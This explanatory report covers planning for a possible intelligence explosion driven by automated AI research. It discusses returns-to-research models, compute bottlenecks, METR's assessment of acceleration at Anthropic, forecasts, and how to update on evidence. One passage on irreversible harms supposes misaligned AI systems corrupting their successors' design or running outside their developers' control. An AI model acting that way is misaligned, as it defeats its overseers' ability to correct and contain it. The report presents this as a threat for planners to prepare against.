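# Planning for rapid AI self-improvement without assuming it will happen

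## What the plan is for: the event and the planning problem

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI), driven by AI systems themselves, that would compress years of advances into months or less. The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea in 1965, and for decades it remained largely speculative. It is now a practical question for governments, AI developers and standards bodies, because AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. Researchers disagree about whether progress will accelerate sharply within a few years, speed up for a while and then level off, or continue at about its present pace, so a plan has to allow for all three.

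*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) collects AI companies' own figures on how much of their research and development (R&D) work has shifted to AI systems. Its 22 authors include employees of two of those companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. At Anthropic, AI systems wrote a low single-digit percentage of approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. The share of R&D work that they completed with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1% early in 2026 to 26% in August. OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people finish in hours or days.

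### Why automation does not entail an explosion

Automated AI research means AI research and development that AI systems carry out, from writing code to choosing and running experiments. Many papers call it AI R&D automation. Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build even better ones. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" even when humans do almost all the work and the gains soon taper off, while other writers reserve it for full automation.

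"Intelligence explosion" needs similar care because it is used in two senses. Chan and colleagues mean the compression of years of progress into months. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter, mathematical definition, in which AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. A tenfold speed-up that lasted a year and then stopped would meet only the looser definition. That definition is more useful to a planner, since a year of tenfold progress would strain any institution, whether or not capabilities were on course to reach infinity.

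I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". His argument leaves out how hard the next improvement is to find. If AI systems took over every research task at a company tomorrow and did the work five times as fast, progress would jump. But it would keep accelerating only if each improvement made the systems better at research by more than enough to offset the greater difficulty of the next one. Otherwise progress would slow again, even with research fully automated.

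Automation can also produce a temporary spurt of progress. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which AI research improves only some of the algorithms that go into a model. If training depends on two processes that each use half the compute, and AI systems can improve one but not the other, then even reducing the improved process's compute to zero only doubles overall efficiency. Some components also have little room to improve. For example, code that already runs at 50% of the speed the hardware allows can at most double in speed. The acceleration might also stay narrow, with AI systems improving rapidly at tasks that a computer can check, such as optimising algorithms, but slowly at most of what the wider economy needs.

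A rough calculation in the same paper suggests that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite score of AI performance, would have to raise research productivity by about 15% for that to happen. They put the recent gain at no more than about 9% per point. This is an upper limit because it is based on Anthropic engineers' estimate of a fourfold speed-up, which Cunningham and colleagues think is too high. They also think the gain per point is rising.

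### The software feedback loop

AI can speed up its own progress through better hardware or better software. Chan and colleagues focus on software because its feedback loop is much shorter. New chips require years of manufacturing and construction, but a company can use an improved model for research almost as soon as it exists.

The loop begins when AI systems become good enough at research to add to the workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing hardware to generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. In one test of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, roughly a human working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though the true number could be about ten times higher or lower. Leading AI companies currently employ thousands. The estimate assumes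 expert-level systems that cost no more to run than today's, and it doesn't account for the quality of their output.

This workforce then looks for better software: algorithms, training data, code, or ways of organising the research. Some discoveries reduce the computing power a given system needs to run, so the company can run more copies on the same machines. Others reduce the computing power needed to train a system of a given ability, so the company can train a more capable one. The next round of research then starts with a larger or more capable workforce, and the cycle repeats.

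This kind of feedback is not new, since engineers have long used computers to design better computers. The difference is how much of the work the computers do. While humans do most of the research, a better AI system speeds up only a small part of it. As AI systems take over more tasks, each software advance speeds up more of the work that leads to the next.

Chan and colleagues name four frictions that work against rapid AI self-improvement. Ideas get harder to find. Experiments need computing power, and training needs data. Some tasks may be hard to automate. And some steps, especially long training runs, take time no matter how many researchers there are.

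### Diminishing returns and the number r

Economists have studied diminishing returns to research in many fields, including computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, where sustaining the same rate of progress has taken more and more researchers. The returns to research effort, written r, measure how severe this problem is. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) explain that r is 1 if doubling the research input eventually doubles the quality of the software, and 2 if it quadruples the quality.

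The supplementary material to Chan and colleagues gives the model behind the number. Let A be software quality and E the effective amount of research labour. Then

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where β measures how much harder ideas get to find as quality rises, and λ how much extra progress comes from extra labour at a given moment. A λ below 1 means that parallel work loses something, for instance because researchers duplicate each other's efforts. After full automation the researchers are themselves software, so E grows in proportion to A. The proportional growth rate of A then depends on A^(λ−β), and each doubling of software quality multiplies the pace of progress by 2^(λ−β). The ratio λ/β is r. (Ord uses the same letter for 1 + λ − β, so the two sets of values are not comparable.)

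In the simplest case, parallel work loses no efficiency, so λ is 1 and the multiplier is 2^(1−1/r). The table uses this multiplier for four values of r, with the first doubling set at 4.5 months. Chan and colleagues use that figure for the recent rate of software-driven improvement in training efficiency.

| r | Pace after each doubling, as a multiple of the pace before | Length of the fifth doubling | Time for five doublings (a 32-fold gain) |
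|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.74 | 14.8 months | 44 months |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 4.5 months | 22.5 months |
| 1.2 | 1.12 | 2.8 months | 18 months |
| 1.9 | 1.39 | 1.2 months | 13 months |

Progress continues but keeps slowing if r is 0.7. It speeds up if r is 1.2, but five doublings take only four or five months less than they would at a steady pace. The case for a dramatic event depends on r being well above 1 and staying there. It can't stay there forever, because software will eventually reach physical and computational limits, and nobody knows how far off those are.

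Chan and colleagues take their values from Ho and Whitfill, whose central estimates for three subfields of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. Averaging the components gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and so a multiplier of about 1.31 per doubling. With these values, the pace of progress rises tenfold in about 17 months, at which point a year's worth of today's progress takes about five weeks. A λ of 1.40 is odd because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, with no loss from duplicated work. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic and hope that the data determine the ratio of λ to β more precisely than either value alone. With the same ratio and λ set to 1, the multiplier falls to 1.21 and the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months.

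The ratio is uncertain. For language models, the 90% credible interval runs from 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two subfields include values at which progress fades: 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision and 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting published papers in each subfield, which misses ideas that come from elsewhere. For example, residual connections, a standard component of language models, drew heavily on work in computer vision. For research output, they had only an average growth rate for each subfield, not a year-by-year series.

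Estimates of r may be too high because AI companies were rapidly adding computing power throughout the period, and some of the progress credited to software may have depended on that added power. But most estimates omit improvements made after an AI model's initial training, which would make them too low. Economists built the underlying model for economies that grow by a few percent a year, and nobody has tested it on a research workforce that multiplies within months.

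### Compute

The estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 ignore any limit from computing power (compute), and much of the disagreement about an explosion is over that omission. In their appendix, Ho and Whitfill consider the case where research needs both labour and compute, and compute accounts for about two-thirds of the contribution. Automation multiplies the labour but the stock of machines stays fixed, so research gets only a third of the benefit. The estimates then fall to between 0.4 and 0.63, all in the range where progress fades.

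That calculation assumes that labour can partly stand in for compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure whether it can in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution between research compute and staff from how each company's mix of the two changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. Plentiful labour can make up for scarce compute if the elasticity is above 1, but if it is below 1, the scarce input limits what the plentiful one can achieve.

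Whitfill and Wu's baseline model estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power at 2.58, which means that researchers can easily make do with fewer machines. They then assumed that what matters is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, so that experiments need more computing power as models grow. The estimate dropped to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero means that extra researchers add nothing unless the number of large experiments grows too. In that case, a software-only explosion would require ideas to become easier to find as software improves, which they consider fairly implausible.

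Neither figure deserves much weight. They rest on 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Because they lacked data, Whitfill and Wu also set research compute at one-third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its R&D compute that year for experiments and 10% for final training runs. Using the wrong constant ratio would not bias the regression, but a change in the true ratio over the decade would distort both results, the second one badly.

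Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, finds that the algorithmic advances that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate. But Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, and that automated researchers might get better at it.

A compute limit would also allow a great deal of acceleration before it took effect. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, an essay by Tom Davidson, works through a standard formula in which labour and compute are mild complements, with an elasticity of about 0.83. Unlimited AI labour would then raise the pace of software progress about 30-fold and no further. An economist could fairly say that compute prevents an explosion in this case, but even a third of that speed-up would still worry a regulator.

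Data is a related constraint. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that the supply of internet text is on track to grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress past 2028. Models can generate their own training data in fields where a computer can check the answers, such as mathematics, programming and much of AI research. Biology, by contrast, depends on slower and more expensive feedback from the physical world.

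### Tasks that resist automation, and steps that take time

If people still had to do a tenth of the research work themselves, at their current speed, even infinitely fast AI systems could make research at most ten times faster. How much this limit matters depends on how quickly the human share shrinks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this by assuming that each 1% rise in the level of technology reduces the share of tasks only humans can do by a fixed percentage. The model covers only the substitution of AI for human thinking and leaves out compute bottlenecks. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical result that sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research can overcome such bottlenecks, and acknowledge that nobody has data on which tasks will remain hard to automate.

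Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere. Fifteen distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. Two said the hard part is telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI systems can already produce many ideas.

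Training runs are the clearest example of a step that takes time, because they can last three months or more. Ord calls the time needed to complete one round of the feedback loop the generation time. If this time is fixed, Ord shows, progress cannot approach a vertical asymptote, however large the improvement in each round, although it can still be very fast.

Companies can shorten the cycle by improving a model repeatedly after its initial training instead of starting again. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* points out that more efficient algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs cheaper, so runs could also become progressively shorter. But efficiency gains used to shorten a run cannot also be used to make the model more capable. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much slow processes would hold progress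 back.

### The planning problem

Most of what a government could do to prepare is slow. Chan and colleagues point out that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to establish. A software feedback loop might start and finish in less time than that.

The evidence may come late, and companies will hold much of it because they use their newest systems internally before anyone else sees them. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, and 17 of them expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. They cited the advantage over competitors and the compute that serving customers takes away from research. Because much of the evidence will be internal, Chan and colleagues want policymakers to consider mandatory reporting.

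Waiting matters partly because governments could not repair some of the damage afterwards. AI systems with aims their developers did not intend might corrupt the design of their successors, or keep running on machines outside their developers' control. A state or company with a decisive lead might dismantle the institutions that could have restrained it. Ord adds that large jumps between successive models would take away society's chance to learn from the ill effects of the systems in between.

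Early action has drawbacks too. Bad rules tend to stay in force, and Chan and colleagues warn that a poorly drafted power to slow research could let a government hold back every company except a favoured one. Slowing research would also postpone medical and scientific benefits. One researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues thought that fixed limits would hinder useful work if set too early and be useless when needed if set too late.

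Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" in the second *International AI Safety Report*, which was written with guidance from over 100 experts. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that AI progress up to 2030 will slow, continue at its present pace or accelerate dramatically.

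Ordinary risk management offers limited help because it relies on known odds. An insurer does not know which house will burn, but records of past fires show roughly how many will, and that is enough to set a premium. Under deep uncertainty, people lack such a record and disagree about how the process works, so they cannot agree on the odds. On the compute question, for example, the same 27 observations yield an estimate of 2.58 or −0.10 depending on which model of research one believes, and an average of the two would describe a world that neither model supports. A planner can still state probabilities, but has to treat them as judgements and expect to revise them.

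Three terms are useful in planning for rapid AI self-improvement. A signpost is an observable fact that shows which future is becoming more likely, such as the share of research tasks that AI systems complete unaided. A trigger is a signpost value, set in advance, at which someone must take a specified action. Lead time is how long a measure takes to work once someone has decided on it.

A government that waits for progress to accelerate before preparing may respond too late. On Chan and colleagues' central figures, the pace of software progress would double about nine months after full automation and reach ten times its starting level at about 17 months. If a government detected the doubling at once and then began to set up an inspection system with a two-year lead time, the inspectors would start work about 16 months after the tenfold point. To be ready in time, the government would have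 to act on a sign that appears well before progress visibly accelerates, when that sign would also be consistent with no explosion at all.

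## Estimating how likely and how fast it is

Planners have to estimate the probability of an intelligence explosion from evidence on narrower questions: how fast AI is improving now, how much of that speed comes from automated research, and whether those gains lead to further gains. For most of 2026, the evidence on the first two questions came almost entirely from the AI companies. On 5 November, an outside group published an assessment of one of these companies, and within days several forecasters had changed their predicted dates.

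### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests what advanced AI models can do. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

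Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks are ones a program or a language model can grade. The staff disagreed with one another and called the estimate highly uncertain. They would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

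The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval understates the uncertainty because it assumes one way of analysing the scores. Bot Mutiny reports estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 with other analysis choices, and the estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests this gap could arise because Anthropic understated its earlier progress, which would exaggerate the rise, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

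The baseline matters too. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that several measures of capability began rising faster in 2024, apparently because of a new training method, at about the time that companies released the first reasoning models. METR's baseline begins in March 2024, so it already includes most of this earlier acceleration, which makes a further doubling more striking. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are hard to verify, and METR has the same doubt about its own figure.

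The result depends partly on models that nobody outside the company could test. Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model had reported an acceleration of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October. Someone who followed only released models would have seen a smaller acceleration, and seen it later.

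METR's staff guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. They are confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. The interviews and staff surveys are consistent with AI having doubled the pace, but METR's staff think other factors played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI mostly assists people and can't yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though they reported "signs of life".

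If the pace of progress rises from 1 to 1.9 and AI accounts for 80% of the rise, then AI alone multiplies the pace by about 1.7. If the pace rises only to 1.4, the same share gives a multiplier of about 1.3. The difference matters because the most widely discussed forecasts of November 2026 start from 1.7.

METR found no sign that limits on algorithms, compute or data would block further progress in the next 12 months. Its staff are not confident about this, because their view of the bottlenecks changed several times as they received more detailed information. Their estimate of the acceleration may be too low if automation spreads to more research tasks, or too high if they have given too little weight to causes other than AI or if Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow.

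Outsiders can check little of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He may be right, but planners cannot tell how much of the removed evidence repeats what was already public.

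There are other reasons for caution. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. However, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports in his newsletter, thezvi, that the team had not expected a substantial acceleration. If so, the private data changed their minds, which makes their conclusion better evidence than if the data had confirmed their expectations.

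### The companies' own figures

Company figures often look more dramatic than METR's, mainly because they measure something narrower. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before. It added that this was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it counts quantity and ignores quality. Thomas Kwa argued in METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, an eightfold rise in code implies that coding agents make an individual researcher a little more than twice as productive.

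Anthropic also reports results on internal tests. On its hardest and least specified coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In another test, each new model tries to make training code run faster. The speed-up rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. Tom's Hardware points out that nobody had audited these figures and that Anthropic published them days after filing to go public. The second test also has a clear, measurable goal, which suits AI systems better than most research does.

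Employees' own estimates are the least reliable. In informal Slack polls, staff using Anthropic's best internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what they had reported for an earlier model a few months before. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, since people answered with little effort and a gain for one person does not carry over to the whole company. In its own survey, METR (2026) had already warned that respondents struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's February risk report criticised the size and framing of the company's staff survey and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

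*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, examines what an earlier claim of a fourfold productivity gain would mean if it were true. On Redwood's reading, Anthropic would be just as happy if it lost all AI assistance and its technical staff instead did four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. Redwood considered that very unlikely. METR's result makes a large gain easier to believe. Research also depends on compute, so staff must become much more than 1.7 times as productive to make overall progress 1.7 times as fast.

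Even a company's published summary of its own data can mislead. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below 2 and described a higher true figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public statement was accurate, but most readers would have inferred a much smaller number.

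OpenAI has published less that outsiders can compare. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company announced that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, has acknowledged that the company may fail completely to reach that goal.

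### Whether the acceleration will feed itself

The pace can double even if the loop does not sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues show that the outcome depends on the product of the elasticities around each feedback loop, where an elasticity measures how strongly one step responds to the one before. Suppose a 10% better model makes research 5% more productive, and 10% more productive research makes the next model 8% better. The elasticities are 0.5 and 0.8, so their product is 0.4. An initial improvement of 10% then leads to a further 4%, then 1.6%, and the total gain levels off at about 17%, compared with 10% without the loop.

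Their rough calculation, described earlier, put the loop below the self-sustaining level, but it didn't use METR's results. A higher AI-driven pace would raise their estimate if the AI systems' scores had risen by the same amount, but METR also found that the scores rose faster.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the same threshold with a number modelled on the reproduction number of an epidemic. When the number is above 1, each development cycle amplifies the improvement from the last, and when it is below 1, the improvement shrinks. In this model, AI research can pass the threshold before anyone sees progress accelerate, and progress can be very fast without passing it, which complicates planning.

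A planner therefore needs to know more than the current speed. Useful measurements include the length of a development cycle, how much of each improvement carries over to the next model, and how quickly problems are getting harder. METR saw data on several of these, but Anthropic redacted much of it.

### The forecasts

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI systems automate coding and then AI research by 2027. The group's forecasts have since moved both later and earlier. By January 2026, its forecasters expected autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in about 2034, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră*. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028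 because coding agents had improved faster than the forecasters expected. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only slight changes.

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made a much larger revision in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030. All the authors now expected one in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slowed development by much. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

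They extended the recent trend in "research taste", roughly the ability to choose good experiments, and got July or September 2027. Anthropic's figures on how much of its research it has automated pointed to late 2027, and employees' reports of their own productivity pointed to mid-2028. The group also used its existing model of AI progress, keeping only the simulated histories in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. The median date in those histories was February 2027.

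The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly all of them rely on data from one company and several start from the same estimate by METR. The model behind the last method may also be wrong, since even its most aggressive version had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration of at least 1.7 by November, which seems to have happened. The few simulated histories that match the data may be wrong in the same way. Lifland and colleagues examine this possibility and call their analysis highly preliminary.

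Other forecasters expected automation soon before METR published. Jack Clark's *Automating AI Research* (2026) put the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at over 60%. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he has both inside knowledge and a stake in the answer. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raised its estimate for full automation by the same date from about 15% to just under 30%. Kwa's simple eight-parameter model, from February 2026, predicted that 99% of AI research would be automated in about 2032.

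The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveys AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records on earlier forecasting questions). In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If that happened, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Elsewhere, FRI has warned that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. METR's pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, started from the expectation that, if trends held, AI agents might match human researchers on months-long projects in under a decade, which is more moderate than the forecasts of late 2026.

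The doubters make different objections. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, dismissed *AI 2027* as fiction, and in September 2026 he disputed that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is AGI. Whether a current model is AGI is little evidence about whether automated research will accelerate. Malcolm Murray, who helped write the *International AI Safety Report*, told reporters that inertia in the real world would delay a complete transformation of society. That could be true even if research inside a few companies became ten times faster.

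Two other objections concern the measurements more directly. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* argued that steep competition between companies was probably the main force behind progress in 2025, and competition is one possible cause of METR's remaining 20%. The writer Ramez Naam has questioned whether AI companies' own data show any acceleration. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he argued that OpenAI's models had made no clear gains on the company's real research tasks. METR's later report does not settle the point, because it covers only Anthropic and only well-specified tasks.

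According to Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Naam also tried to put Anthropic's score for an earlier model, Mythos Preview, on the same scale as public results. The article raised two doubts about the jump in scores that came with the model. Anthropic might tune its models more to its own internal benchmarks, and Mythos might simply be larger, in which case progress would slow again once compute returned to trend. METR's data largely resolve the doubt about size. The doubt about tuning remains open, given the figure of 1.4 for all developers.

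Total AI revenue can grow at an increasing rate simply because the fastest-growing company makes up more of it. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate early in 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. The combined growth rate rose as Anthropic's share of the total increased, even though neither company was growing faster than before.

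### How definitions spread the dates

Some of the distance between 2027 and 2050 is disagreement about AI, and some comes from forecasters answering different questions.

| Event | Test | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | A company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median, April 2026) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 (Lifland and colleagues, November 2026) |
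| AI research without people | A system could plausibly build its own successor | Over 60% by the end of 2028 (Clark, May 2026) |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 (Lifland and colleagues, November 2026) |
| AGI | AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if before 2100 (FRI's experts, June 2026) |

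The first two tests are easier to pass than they sound. They compare AI working alone with people working alone, so a company could pass both while still getting its best results from people and AI together. Clark's test requires a system that doesn't need people. FRI's test covers every desk job, including many that AI companies have little reason to automate first, and it requires most of a panel to agree that the event has happened.

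The conditions attached to a forecast also matter. FRI's median of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives before 2100, which its experts consider 80% likely. They therefore give AGI by 2050 a chance of roughly 40% (half of 80%), and their unconditional median is later. The AI Futures Project's dates assume no deliberate slowdown. A government considering a slowdown needs that kind of forecast, but a business planning its investments has to allow for the chance that governments will impose one.

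None of the events in the table is an intelligence explosion. Even if research were fully automated, progress could still slow down because of diminishing returns and the frictions described earlier. A planner therefore has to estimate the chance of automation by some date and multiply it by the chance that automation leads to an explosion. Someone who accepts Redwood's figure of just under 30% for full automation by the end of 2028, and sees a two-in-three chance that an explosion would quickly follow, arrives at about 20%. Someone who accepts the same figure but puts the second chance at one in five arrives at about 6%.

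### Calibration and the track records

Forecasters are well calibrated if the things they call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time. The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 20% scores 0.04 if the event doesn't happen and 0.64 if it does, and lower scores are better. Anyone can score 0.25 by saying 50% every time, so a forecaster's predictions are useful only if they average below that.

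Forecasts can be well calibrated without being useful. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. The Brier score also rewards forecasts that distinguish wet days from dry ones. In AI, that would mean giving high probabilities to the benchmarks that AI systems soon master and low probabilities to the rest.

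An intelligence explosion would happen at most once, so evaluators can't judge forecasters by their record of predicting them. They can instead score forecasters on many smaller questions that resolve within months, such as the next model's test results or the share of research tasks that AI completes. But a short record is weak evidence of skill. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives each of ten independent events a 20% chance, there is about an 11% chance that none will happen and a 12% chance that four or more will.

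Forecasts of AI progress have been both too fast and too slow. *AI 2027* was too fast on at least one early test. When it came out, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, was about 64%, and the scenario had it rising to 85% within a few months. Shortly before the deadline, forum commenter tdko noted that the best model had reached 75%, roughly half the predicted gain. Early in 2026, Kokotajlo himself wrote that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario. Ten months later, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's contribution to the pace of progress was five months ahead of the scenario.

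Both judgements could be correct, since a benchmark score measures what a model can do on a fixed set of tasks, while the later comparison concerns how much AI speeds up research. Benchmarks can also overstate how useful a model is. METR found that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written fixes that passed SWE-bench's automatic tests.

Many of the forecasting errors in 2026 were underestimates of how fast AI would progress. Kokotajlo and colleagues admitted in April that coding agents had improved faster than they expected. Redwood nearly doubled its probability of full automation by the end of 2028. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, thezvi reports, and the AI Futures Project gave METR's apparent result less than a 4% chance. If that result is right, a 4% forecast gets a Brier score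 of 0.92, close to the worst possible. But METR's figure is an estimate with a wide range, and if AI's true acceleration of progress is 1.3 times, the same forecast was a good one.

These errors are a reason to widen a forecast and shift it somewhat earlier, but not to adopt whichever forecast is currently shortest. The AI Futures Project moved its forecast from 2027 to the early 2030s and back within about 19 months, and a government that rebuilt its plans around each new date would not have finished any of them.

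### Updating on one report

Bayes' rule shows how far a single report should move a probability. The planner who put the chance of an intelligence explosion before the end of 2028 at 20% can picture 100 possible futures, 20 of which have an explosion by then. The planner then estimates how often a report like METR's would appear in those 20 futures and in the other 80.

Suppose that 20 out of 100 possible futures contain an explosion, and that the report would appear in 60% of those and 20% of the rest. The report is then three times as likely to appear if an explosion is coming. It appears in 12 futures with an explosion and 16 without, so seeing it raises the probability of an explosion from 20% to 12 out of 28, or about 43%. If the report would instead appear in 40% of the futures without an explosion, it is only 1.5 times as likely to appear if one is coming. It then appears in 12 futures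 with an explosion and 32 without, and the probability rises to only about 27%.

The choice between these two figures depends on what the planner already knew. A temporary spurt of progress would also produce a doubling for a while, and anyone who had read Anthropic's figure of 1.7 would have been less surprised by 1.9. Both points favour the smaller update. Someone who had tracked only released models and expected AI to add 20% to the pace learned much more and should update more.

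Jumping from 20% to 80% would be an over-reaction. It would require evidence that is 16 times as likely if an explosion is coming as if one isn't. A report that appears in 60% of futures with an explosion would have to appear in fewer than 4% of futures without one. That low figure is very hard to defend, because a spurt could easily produce the same numbers. Mowshowitz, who puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, warned in thezvi that some people were treating superintelligence that year as the baseline.

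People also over-react by counting the same evidence more than once. News coverage, revised forecasts and commentary followed METR's report, much of it based on the same estimate. Suppose a planner treated METR's report, the AI Futures Project's new dates and a third expert's reaction to them as separate evidence, each three times as likely if an explosion is coming as if it isn't. The planner's probability of an explosion would rise from 20% to 87%. If the second and third contain nothing new, it should still be 43%.

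Staying at 20% is also a mistake, unless the report was equally likely either way. A planner who had predicted that diminishing returns would prevent any marked acceleration can't reasonably say it was. Dismissing the report because Anthropic redacted so much of it also leaves the estimate at 20%. The redactions justify a smaller update, because METR might have misread evidence that nobody else can examine, but the judgement of people who saw that evidence is still evidence.

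People will start from different priors, so a planning team can run the same calculation for several and keep the whole range.

| Probability before the report | If the evidence is 1.5 times likelier | If it is 3 times likelier |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 25% |
| 20% | 27% | 43% |
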